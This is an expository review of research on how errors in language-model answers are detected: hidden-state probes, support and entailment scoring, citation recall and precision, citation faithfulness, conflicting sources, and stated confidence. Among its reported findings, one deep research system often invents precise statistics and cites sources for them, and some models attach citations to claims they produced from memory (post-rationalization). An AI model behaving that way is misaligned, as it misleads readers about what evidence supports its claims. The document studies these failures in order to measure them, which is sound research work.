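Errors that a model makes by itself are a harder test. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its own answers. It accepted 68% of the wrong ones. A probe on the hidden state just after each wrong answer predicted whether the model would reject it, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best prediction without hidden states, which used stated confidence and token probabilities, reached 0.715. However, the probe was predicting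 the model's verdict rather than the truth. When the model changed a wrong answer, a probe could only weakly predict whether the new one would be right (AUROC 0.614).

### Whether a model can judge itself better than others can

If a model's hidden states contain private information about its chances of being right, they should predict its errors better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen2.5-72B's were 78.2% accurate.

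Those two figures are weak evidence, because Llama3-70B gets 78.3% of such questions right, so a program that always predicted success would do equally well. The same paper has a more convincing result. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the past successes and failures of eight models and showed it both the question and the answer. Without access to Llama3-70B's hidden states, it ranked that model's answers far better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.265 in AUROC. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise reports that models trained to predict their own behavior did no better than other models trained on the same data.

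In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can miss private information because models tend to fail on the same questions. The three models they tested agreed in success or failure on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that uses Llama's states to predict whether Llama will answer correctly will therefore usually predict Gemma's result too. To remove the effect of this agreement, the researchers trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one of the two models being compared got right and the other got wrong. The probes used a model's internal state at the end of the question, before any answer.

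The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for a probe on the model's own states than for the best probe on another model's states. Each range covers three sets of factual questions or two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Factual, all questions | Factual, disagreements only | Mathematics, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
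| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

When the researchers looked only at disagreements, each model's own states had a small but statistically significant advantage over another model's states on factual questions in all nine combinations. They had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared from about the tenth to fifteenth layer and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this is because each model retrieves facts from its own memory, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. This fits the Orlik example, since whether a model stored the year from the obituary depends on that model's training, and another model's states would not show it.

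The factual advantage of about 5% reported in the paper is a share of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect 1, not five points of AUROC. The published figures imply that a probe on a model's own states had an AUROC of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. The probes therefore do detect some private information, but most of their usefulness comes from information that other models share.

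### Familiar names and missing facts

A probe can show that information is present in a hidden state without showing that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in 2025 in its online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic's tools break a model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to be active for one recognisable thing, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name.

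Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a reasonable continuation because the next words are likely to name a sport. In a chat, the model refused to answer about Batkin because of a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these, while features for known answers and known people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them.

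The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

The researchers also asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the right field that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

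This evidence comes from one model and a handful of prompts. Some interventions failed. For example, strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. A later note in Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the "I don't know" features also respond to role-play. Asking the model to act as a child strengthened them even for a question it could normally answer.

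### Probes on new subjects

A probe trained on one subject often fails on another. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the five other subjects. Some of this drop probably comes from differences in the task. For example, the finance questions asked whether a phrase was positive or negative, so a wrong answer was a misjudged tone rather than an invented fact.

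*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar failure when probes are used on datasets they weren't trained on. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, although probes trained on each of those datasets worked well on it. The paper recommends training on several datasets at once. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports this recommendation with results from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked on the other four, but they missed false statements made to please the user. A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them. This shows that one probe can detect many types of falsehood, but not that it will detect a type missing from its training.

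Small changes of wording can make a probe fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes early-layer probes that were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, consistently scoring true statements as false. They had presumably learned to associate "Paris" with "France", and both words still appear together in "Paris is not in France". Middle-layer probes handled negation well.

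*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that uses only the words. The probes do better, but the classifier can be easy to beat. When researchers trained both on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one is smaller, the classifier got every statement wrong. The probes got 7% right with Llama 2 13B and 55% with Llama 2 70B, where guessing would get 50%. Anyone who wants a probe to check dates in the history of botany should therefore test it on such dates.

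### Recognition, expected correctness and evidence

These signals measure, in large part, whether a model recognises the subject of a question. Ashuach and colleagues could still predict much of a model's success on factual questions after reducing the questions to their names and nouns. Claude's "known answer" features also responded to Karpathy's name when Claude lacked the fact that the question asked for. Recognition is useful for deciding which questions to check first, but a model can recognise Newton and still get the year of his appointment wrong.

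The better probes estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. They can rank several answers to one question, as in *Inside-Out*, because they have learned which internal states usually accompany right answers. But as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out, correctness is a relation between the output and the world, and a model need not represent it. If a model has learned a widely repeated misprint of a date, its internal state may look the same as when it recalls a correct one. Ashuach and colleagues cite research that found this similarity when models retrieve incorrect knowledge. Probes may therefore miss some of the consistent errors that repeated sampling misses.

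Hidden states can reflect evidence when the evidence is in the model's input, but a probe trained on them may still rely on something else. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its success came from how plausible each conclusion sounded. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the probe was responding to the premises in those cases.

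*Grounding Probes* (2026) applies this to documents. One model reads a passage and another model's text about it, and a probe on the reader's hidden states detects statements that the passage doesn't support, with an AUROC of 0.894. The probe needs no access to the model that wrote the text. A year recalled from training is different, because the obituary is no longer there for a model to read. A high score for 1931 would mean that the model's state resembled those that came with right answers in the probe's training set. An editor couldn't tell from the score whether the obituary exists or whether the newspaper got the date right.

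## Support from retrieved documents

When a search step has retrieved the obituary, an editor can check the year the model gave against it. Programs can do this automatically and produce a support score, which measures how fully a document entails a claim.

### How a program scores support

The program first splits the answer into claims, usually with a language model. "Hanne Orlik, a botanist, took up her chair in 1931" becomes one claim about her profession and one about when she took up her chair. The program then pairs each claim with a passage, either one the answer cites or any the search returned, and a judge decides whether the passage entails the claim. The answer's score is the share of its claims that pass.

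The judge is often an entailment model, like the ones that group answers for semantic entropy. It gives each pair three probabilities that add up to 1. For the obituary and the claim about 1931, these might be 0.95 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.04 for neither, so the support score is 0.95. A general language model can also act as the judge, but it takes more computation.

A low score can mean that the passage contradicts the claim or that it doesn't address it. The obituary contradicts an answer of 1927, but it may not mention whether Orlik worked in Vienna. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) cites a benchmark that labels these cases separately, as "evident conflict" and "baseless information". A program that keeps only the probability of entailment can't distinguish the two cases, even though another document might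 still support the claim about Vienna.

Developers typically train entailment models on pairs of sentences, and *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) notes that the models do worse when the evidence is spread over several sentences or a whole document. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) found the models worse than simple text similarity at ranking such evidence, probably because they score a sentence that supports only part of a claim almost as low as an irrelevant one.

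### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures that are now standard for answers with citations. Citation recall is the share of statements entailed by their cited passages taken together. A statement without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation fails if its statement is unsupported, or if the cited passage doesn't entail the statement by itself but the other cited passages together do.

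Suppose a search returns three passages. A yearbook gives Orlik's date of birth as 1 January 1897, a newspaper reports that she was 34 when she took up the chair, and a history of the botanic garden describes a greenhouse. The model writes four claims with five citations.

| Claim | Cited passages | Supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlik was born in 1897 | Yearbook, garden history | Yes | 1 of 2 |
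| She took up the chair in 1931 | Yearbook, newspaper | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| She had worked in Vienna for six years | Newspaper | No | 0 of 1 |
| She had studied botany at university | None | No | None to count |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The garden history does not count toward precision because the yearbook alone entails the year of birth. The yearbook and the newspaper both count for the second claim because inferring the year of the appointment requires the two together.

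Suppose the model also cites the obituary, which states the year 1931. The yearbook and the newspaper no longer count for that claim, since neither entails it alone and the obituary makes each unnecessary. Precision drops to 2/6, or 33%, even though the claim now has more evidence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks passages that partially support a statement.

An answer can be about as accurate with much worse citations. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT included 40.4% of the correct short answers when given five retrieved passages, and its citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and a program attached the best-matching passages afterwards, it included 38.3% of the correct answers, but citation recall fell to 26.7%.

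Citation recall is still low in some newer systems. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), people checked the answers of commercial search engines, and Bing Chat's recall was 58.7%. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues tested three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several models search the web and write a long report together. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The two studies' tasks and judges differed too much for a direct comparison.

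A statement can fail the recall test without being invented. Hirsch and colleagues traced the failures in AI-Q's reports and found that about 31% were claims that the system's own material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out one of the sources. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the failures were unsupported claims. The system often made up a precise statistic and cited a source for it.

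### Whether a scorer works on new data

People who build these systems often treat support scorers as interchangeable. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, audited eight of them on answers that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by the cited evidence. The table gives AUROCs for five of the eight. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the words in the claim and the passage. The general entailment model was trained on everyday sentence pairs, and the fact-checking model on claims about Wikipedia. MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

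| Data set | Word overlap | BERTScore | General entailment | Fact-checking entailment | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| LFQA | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.608 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.791 |

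Of the eight scorers, the general entailment model was the best on the short claims of AttributedQA but close to chance on the long answers of LFQA, where BERTScore was best. No scorer was close to the best on all of the first four datasets, which make up the main test.

The same entailment model scored best on HAGRID, whose answers are also long, so long answers don't explain its collapse on LFQA. Long evidence may be part of the cause, because HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations while LFQA's passages run to about 320 words. Doubling the model's input limit didn't help (it scored 0.527 instead of 0.531). The other two trained models did much better on LFQA, so the problem is with this model rather than with entailment models in general.

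A developer might respond by choosing the scorer with the best average on the data sets already tested. Ding and colleagues tried this by leaving out each of the four main sets in turn and choosing a scorer based on the other three. With LFQA left out, they chose the general entailment model, which scored 0.378 lower in AUROC on LFQA than the best scorer for that set. With AttributedQA left out, they chose BERTScore, which fell short by 0.212. The average shortfall was 0.172. Using MiniCheck on every set would have reduced it to 0.044, but identifying MiniCheck as the better choice required results from all four sets.

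Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model, was a steadier judge, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four sets, but it cost roughly a hundred times as much and 15% of its replies contained no usable score. Adding a second judge provides limited reassurance because the two can share mistakes, as can happen when a second model is asked to confirm an answer. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at 0.83 but with the human labels at only about 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

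### Why a cutoff doesn't travel

A scorer that ranks claims equally well on two collections can still need a different cutoff for each. Suppose that on short passages, supported claims score about 0.9 and unsupported ones about 0.4, so a developer sets the cutoff at 0.65. On long reports, every score is 0.3 lower. The AUROC is the same because the order hasn't changed, but supported claims now score about 0.6, which is below the cutoff, so the program rejects them.

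The proportion of a program's flags that are correct also depends on the share of claims that are unsupported. Suppose a program flags 90% of unsupported claims and 10% of supported ones. If half of all claims are unsupported, 90% of its flags are correct. If only 50 claims in 1,000 are unsupported, it flags 45 of those and 95 supported ones, so 32% of its flags are correct.

Researchers often pick the cutoff that gives the highest F1, as *InterpDetect* (2025) does for two widely used tools, RAGAS and TruLens. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsupported claims that the program flags, so the best cutoff depends on how common unsupported claims are in that collection.

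Detector performance also depends on the kind of error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports F1 scores above 0.8 for every detector on HaluEval, a benchmark of artificial errors, with a trained classifier reaching 0.996. No detector reached 0.7 on benchmarks of errors that models made naturally.

*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses conformal prediction with about 600 known hallucinations per data set to flag at least a chosen share of new ones, but the guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the known ones.

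### Entailment, influence and truth

Even a perfect entailment check would show only whether the cited passage supports the claim, not whether the passage influenced the answer or whether the claim is true. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that fits, they call the result post-rationalization.

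Their example is a question about Germany's capital. A model that already knows the answer might cite a document that says Berlin is the capital, so the citation is correct but unfaithful. It might instead cite a document that praises Berlin's nightlife, because the name matches, which makes the citation incorrect as well as unfaithful.

Here are four ways that an answer about Orlik, with a citation attached, could come about.

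| What happened | Passage entails the claim | Passage influenced it | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model read 1931 in the obituary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It recalled 1931, then cited the obituary | Yes | No | Yes |
| It copied 1927 from a yearbook with a misprint | Yes | Yes | No |
| It misread the obituary and wrote 1897 | No | Yes | No |

A good support score would be high in the first three cases and low in the fourth.

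A language model can cite relevant documents and still make claims they don't support. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten documents for each of 47 scientific questions. The organizers' list of relevant documents included 90% of those GPT-5.5 cited and all of those Claude cited. But a language model judging the answers found that the cited documents supported only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Claude's. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models wrote mostly from memory. The scores alone don't establish that, since a model can also misreport a document it has used. Michaels and Johnson also used a single judge, which they hadn't checked against people.

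### Removing or replacing the passage

To find out whether a passage influenced an answer, researchers change the passage and run the model again. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the simplest version as a formula:

influence = P(claim | passage present) − P(claim | passage removed)

If the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.90 with the obituary in its input and 0.12 without it, the obituary's influence is 0.78. For Newton, the probability of 1669 might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97.

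Removing a passage gives a misleading result when another passage contains the same fact. If the yearbook also gives 1931, removing either document alone might lower the probability only to 0.89. Each document would then seem to have almost no influence, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

Replacing the fact in every passage avoids this. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose a number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. A model that then gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had used its memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Among the four larger models, 89–100% of these claims still had a citation.

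Among the Qwen models, the rate of relying on memory rather than the documents rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of all, nearly twice that of a Qwen model of about the same size. Larger models may have higher rates because they have memorized more. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 13.2% of the claims it could also produce without documents, but for only 2.9% of the others.

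How often a model appears to answer from memory depends partly on how the researchers edit the passages. In an early version they forgot to change the titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the rates. Larger edits also made Qwen2.5-7B keep its original answer more often, 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may well have read the passage. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the false value from the passages and the value from memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong, which is a good way to handle a doubtful document.

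Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims from memory with an entailment model, which did no better than chance (average AUROC 0.51). They argue that such a check is bound to fail because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a sound point about ordinary retrieval, where the documents usually agree with the model's memory, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had deleted the remembered value from every passage. In the Qwen2.5-7B test, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A competent entailment model should have caught nearly all of the 35, so the experiment mostly shows that the entailment models failed to detect a changed number.

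The best signal they found compares the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without the passages. Its average AUROC was 0.79, but claims from memory are so rare that at least 55% of the flags would be false alarms. The signal also detects whether the model has memorized a claim, not whether it used that memory, so a model that has memorized 1931 could still have taken it from the obituary.

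### Moving a citation with four words

Another test leaves the evidence in place and tries to get the model to cite a different passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then took four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, added them to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again.

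In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The citation moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of sentences on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for 9.1% on a third. Khan and Bhuyan summarize this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, though the rate across all three sets is about one in eight. On questions about general web pages, the rate was 2.9%.

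They repeated the test with three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. This training could in principle have taught the agents to rely on their sources. Two of them moved their citations about as often as the original model. The third moved them slightly more often, with a clear difference only on the web pages (5.9% against 2.9%). The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. But they gave every model the same five passages, so the results can't show how the agents cite when they do their own searching.

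The test shows that copied words can lead a model to cite an otherwise irrelevant passage. It doesn't show that one ordinary citation in seven points to a passage the model didn't use, because the original citation, to the article about Ledger, may have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the edited cartoon summary contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages could be following its instructions by citing the summary.

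Khan and Bhuyan's work also casts doubt on a higher figure from Wallat and colleagues, who had used a similar test on one large model, Command R+, and reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues didn't subtract how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan show how much this can matter. In one version of their test, they added words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in 100% of cases before the edit and in 79–90% after it.

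### How one model decides to cite

The Ledger example suggests that matching words can trigger a citation. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to write the opening bracket of a citation or the full stop that ends the sentence.

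Early layers seemed to detect that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The state at the second "Uganda" was especially important. Swapping it between runs could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important. van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

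The researchers could also change whether the model cites by adjusting the relevant components. Making them 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. This doesn't show that citing and answering are separate, because the researchers didn't trace how the model arrives at its answers. They also mapped the mechanism in only one fairly small model, with a single document at a time.

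### Whether corroboration is enough

One could object that how a model arrived at a claim doesn't matter to a reader. If an obituary gives the date as 1931, it supports that date whether the model read the obituary, remembered the date or guessed. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution, and notes that the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it. Historians, too, often know a fact before they look up a reference for it.

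The objection is right for a single claim that someone checks, because whether evidence supports the claim doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the claim.

Knowing which passage influenced a claim is useful even when the claim is wrong. If the model misreads the obituary and dates the appointment to 1897, a search for supporting passages will find nothing. *ContextCite* (2024) argues for looking instead for the passage that caused the statement, because the editor can see the misreading there and correct the date.

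Whether a cited document influenced the answer also matters because a citation can suggest that the uncited evidence agrees. Suppose nine retrieved documents give 1931 and one gives 1927. A model that learned 1927 in training and looks for a matching passage will correctly cite the one document that supports its claim. A reader who opens that document has no reason to suspect that nine others contradict it. If an archive later corrects its records, a model that relies on its training will still give the old date. Even faithful citations wouldn't guarantee a fair use of the evidence, since a model can be influenced by one document and ignore the other nine. A program has to compare the claim with all ten documents to detect this.

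### Claims built from several documents

The yearbook and the newspaper together show that Orlik took up her chair in 1931. But an entailment model that reads them one at a time should answer "neither" both times, because the yearbook doesn't mention the chair and the newspaper doesn't give a year. If the program keeps only the highest score for any single passage, this sound inference gets the same low score as the invention about Vienna.

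Joining the passages before judging them solves this if the judge can do the arithmetic. Some methods don't join them. According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), ARGUE requires every cited document to support the whole sentence, which penalizes sentences that draw on several sources and rewards short, unnatural ones.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims is a partial remedy. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) splits each sentence and checks every claim against all of its citations together. "Orlik was born in 1897 and was 34 when she took up her chair" splits into one claim for each document, but "She took up her chair in 1931" can't be split, so only the two documents together support it.

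Writers often leave out part of the evidence for an inference. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined logic problems in which people had listed the premises behind each conclusion. In 230 cases, the listed premises didn't entail the conclusion, but the full set of premises entailed it in 191 of these (83%). A model that cited only the newspaper for 1931 would make the same mistake, and its claim would fail the recall test even though the yearbook was among the retrieved documents.

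A model can also combine documents into a generalization that none of them justifies. Suppose the newspaper reports that Orlik got her chair at 34, and another document reports that a second woman botanist got hers at 36. The model writes, "Women botanists of the period usually became professors in their thirties." Both documents could be accurate and the claim still false, because two cases don't show what was usual. Every other woman in the field might have waited until fifty.

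Whether a program catches an unsupported generalization depends on its instructions. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs its judge to count a specific instance as support for a general claim. One instance does support "some women botanists became professors in their thirties", but it doesn't support "women botanists usually became professors in their thirties". The prompt also includes a separate label for claims that only several documents together support, which helps a person find the inferences that need checking.

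The inference can fail if the documents are about different people. If the yearbook's Hanne Orlik only shares a name with the botanist, her date of birth is not evidence about the chair. A judge that sees the name twice will probably treat both mentions as the same person.

Research systems appear to make many of their mistakes when they combine documents. Hirsch and colleagues found that components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the component that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The three systems run different models, which may explain part of the difference.

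### Documents that disagree

A standard support score hides disagreement among the documents because it counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it. A claim that one document supports and nine contradict can therefore get a perfect score. Such conflicts are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question was unambiguous.

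Their method labels each claim as supported by, contradicted by or irrelevant to each document, then computes two numbers. The first is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second is the share of a claim's relevant documents that contradict it, averaged over all claims.

Suppose four documents all say that Orlik held a chair of botany, but three date it to 1931 and one to 1930. An answer that says Orlik held the chair and dates it to 1931 has a support score of 1. One of its two claims conflicts with a document, so the share of claims in conflict is 0.5. None of the documents contradicts the claim about the chair and one in four contradicts the date, so the average share of contradicting documents per claim is 0.125.

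Neither number can replace the support score. If all four documents contradicted the date, the first number would fall to 0, because no document would support it. The numbers also depend on how the program splits the answer. The answer "Most sources give 1931, but one gives 1930" handles the conflict well, and the method can count every document as supporting it. But if the program splits it into "sources give 1931" and "a source gives 1930", it may mark both parts as conflicting.

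With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly identified whether the documents conflicted in 93% of 2,293 test cases. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports from documents that disagreed. About half of the claims in the reports conflicted with at least one document and were supported by another. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement hardly helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of such claims fell from 51.3% to 50.4%, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the most detailed instructions.

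Pointing out the specific conflicts worked better. On TruthfulQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of questions correctly with ten retrieved documents, and 89.0% on a second attempt, after being told which documents disagreed. When the documents conflicted, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

One spoiled answer in the same experiments was about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model first said that only importing and selling gum are illegal, which matched the answer key. It changed its answer after seeing several documents that described chewing as illegal too.

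The method gives every document equal weight, so three copies of one obituary count as three documents against a single university register. Liu and colleagues asked a model to rate the trustworthiness of each document before it answered again. This raised the accuracy of one model, gpt-oss-20b, from 85.0% to 85.2%.

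## What models say about their own confidence

The simplest way to judge how far to trust a model's answer is to ask the model how confident it is. This requires no documents, repeated samples or access to hidden states, and anyone can understand a reply such as "90% sure" or "probably 1931". How useful the reply is depends on what the stated confidence is supposed to match.

### Accuracy, internal uncertainty and evidence

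A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. It is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, which researchers estimate from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers. It fits the evidence if the available evidence justifies that level of confidence. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting another.

Suppose a model dates the appointments of 100 professors at Orlik's university and states 60% confidence in each date. If 60 of the dates are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. But when someone repeats the questions, it gives the same year every time for some professors and five different years for others, so stating 60% for every date is not faithful. The 60% also doesn't fit the evidence if the university's register establishes nearly every date.

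A much-copied misprint might lead the model to give 1927 for Orlik in every sample and to write "certainly 1927". The word "certainly" would be faithful to the model's consistent answers, even though the obituary contradicts the date. If 30 of every 100 claims that the model calls certain are wrong, the word is not calibrated.

Confidence can also fit the evidence but fail the other two standards. A model that reads a well-regarded register might state 95% confidence in each date in it, as a careful historian would. When sampled, it might still give a different year half the time because its memory conflicts with the register. And if the register turns out to be a forgery, most of the dates it stated with 95% confidence will be wrong.

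An editor deciding whether to print Orlik's year needs a confidence figure that fits the evidence. Researchers mostly test calibration and faithfulness instead, because an answer key or a set of samples is easier to obtain than a judgment of what the evidence justifies.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) is the broadest recent test of faithfulness, covering 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. In two tasks with free-text answers, they compared the confidence rating with semantic entropy computed from five samples.

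Across the classification tests, the correlation between ratings and probabilities for individual answers averaged 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers first averaged both measures over each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. A chart of averages can therefore look encouraging even though the ratings are little help in identifying which individual answers to doubt.

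One reason is that models use few of the available numbers. If a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99 but rates its confidence in each as 9, the ratings don't show which answers were more probable. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, which passes on only part of the information it receives. When ratings covered a wider range, they correlated more strongly with the probabilities but were also further from them on average.

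The next table compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers compute it by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap in each group and averaging the gaps, with larger groups given more weight.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
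|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rating and probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between rating and probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of the rating | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance. The difference in distance is small and barely statistically significant, but the difference in calibration error is large. The ratings of the models that people chat with are therefore further from their accuracy.

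The tone of a prompt also affects the ratings. Praise, criticism and even irrelevant text before a question raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the probabilities. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

Ratings can still be somewhat useful. When GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, a majority vote was right on 73.1% of questions, and a vote weighted by the model's confidence ratings was right on 78.3%. The test covered only one small model. The two votes also used answers from different prompts, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain.

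Token probabilities aren't a fixed standard either. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of each answer while changing only the text before it, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness the same. They tested five open models on each of four question sets.

Token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.702 in both cases, so it did better than token probabilities with the bare question and worse with the original prompt. Switching between the two prompts changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, whether the researchers measured AUROC or calibration error. It also changed the gap in calibration error between the two signals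 by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original gap of 0.304.

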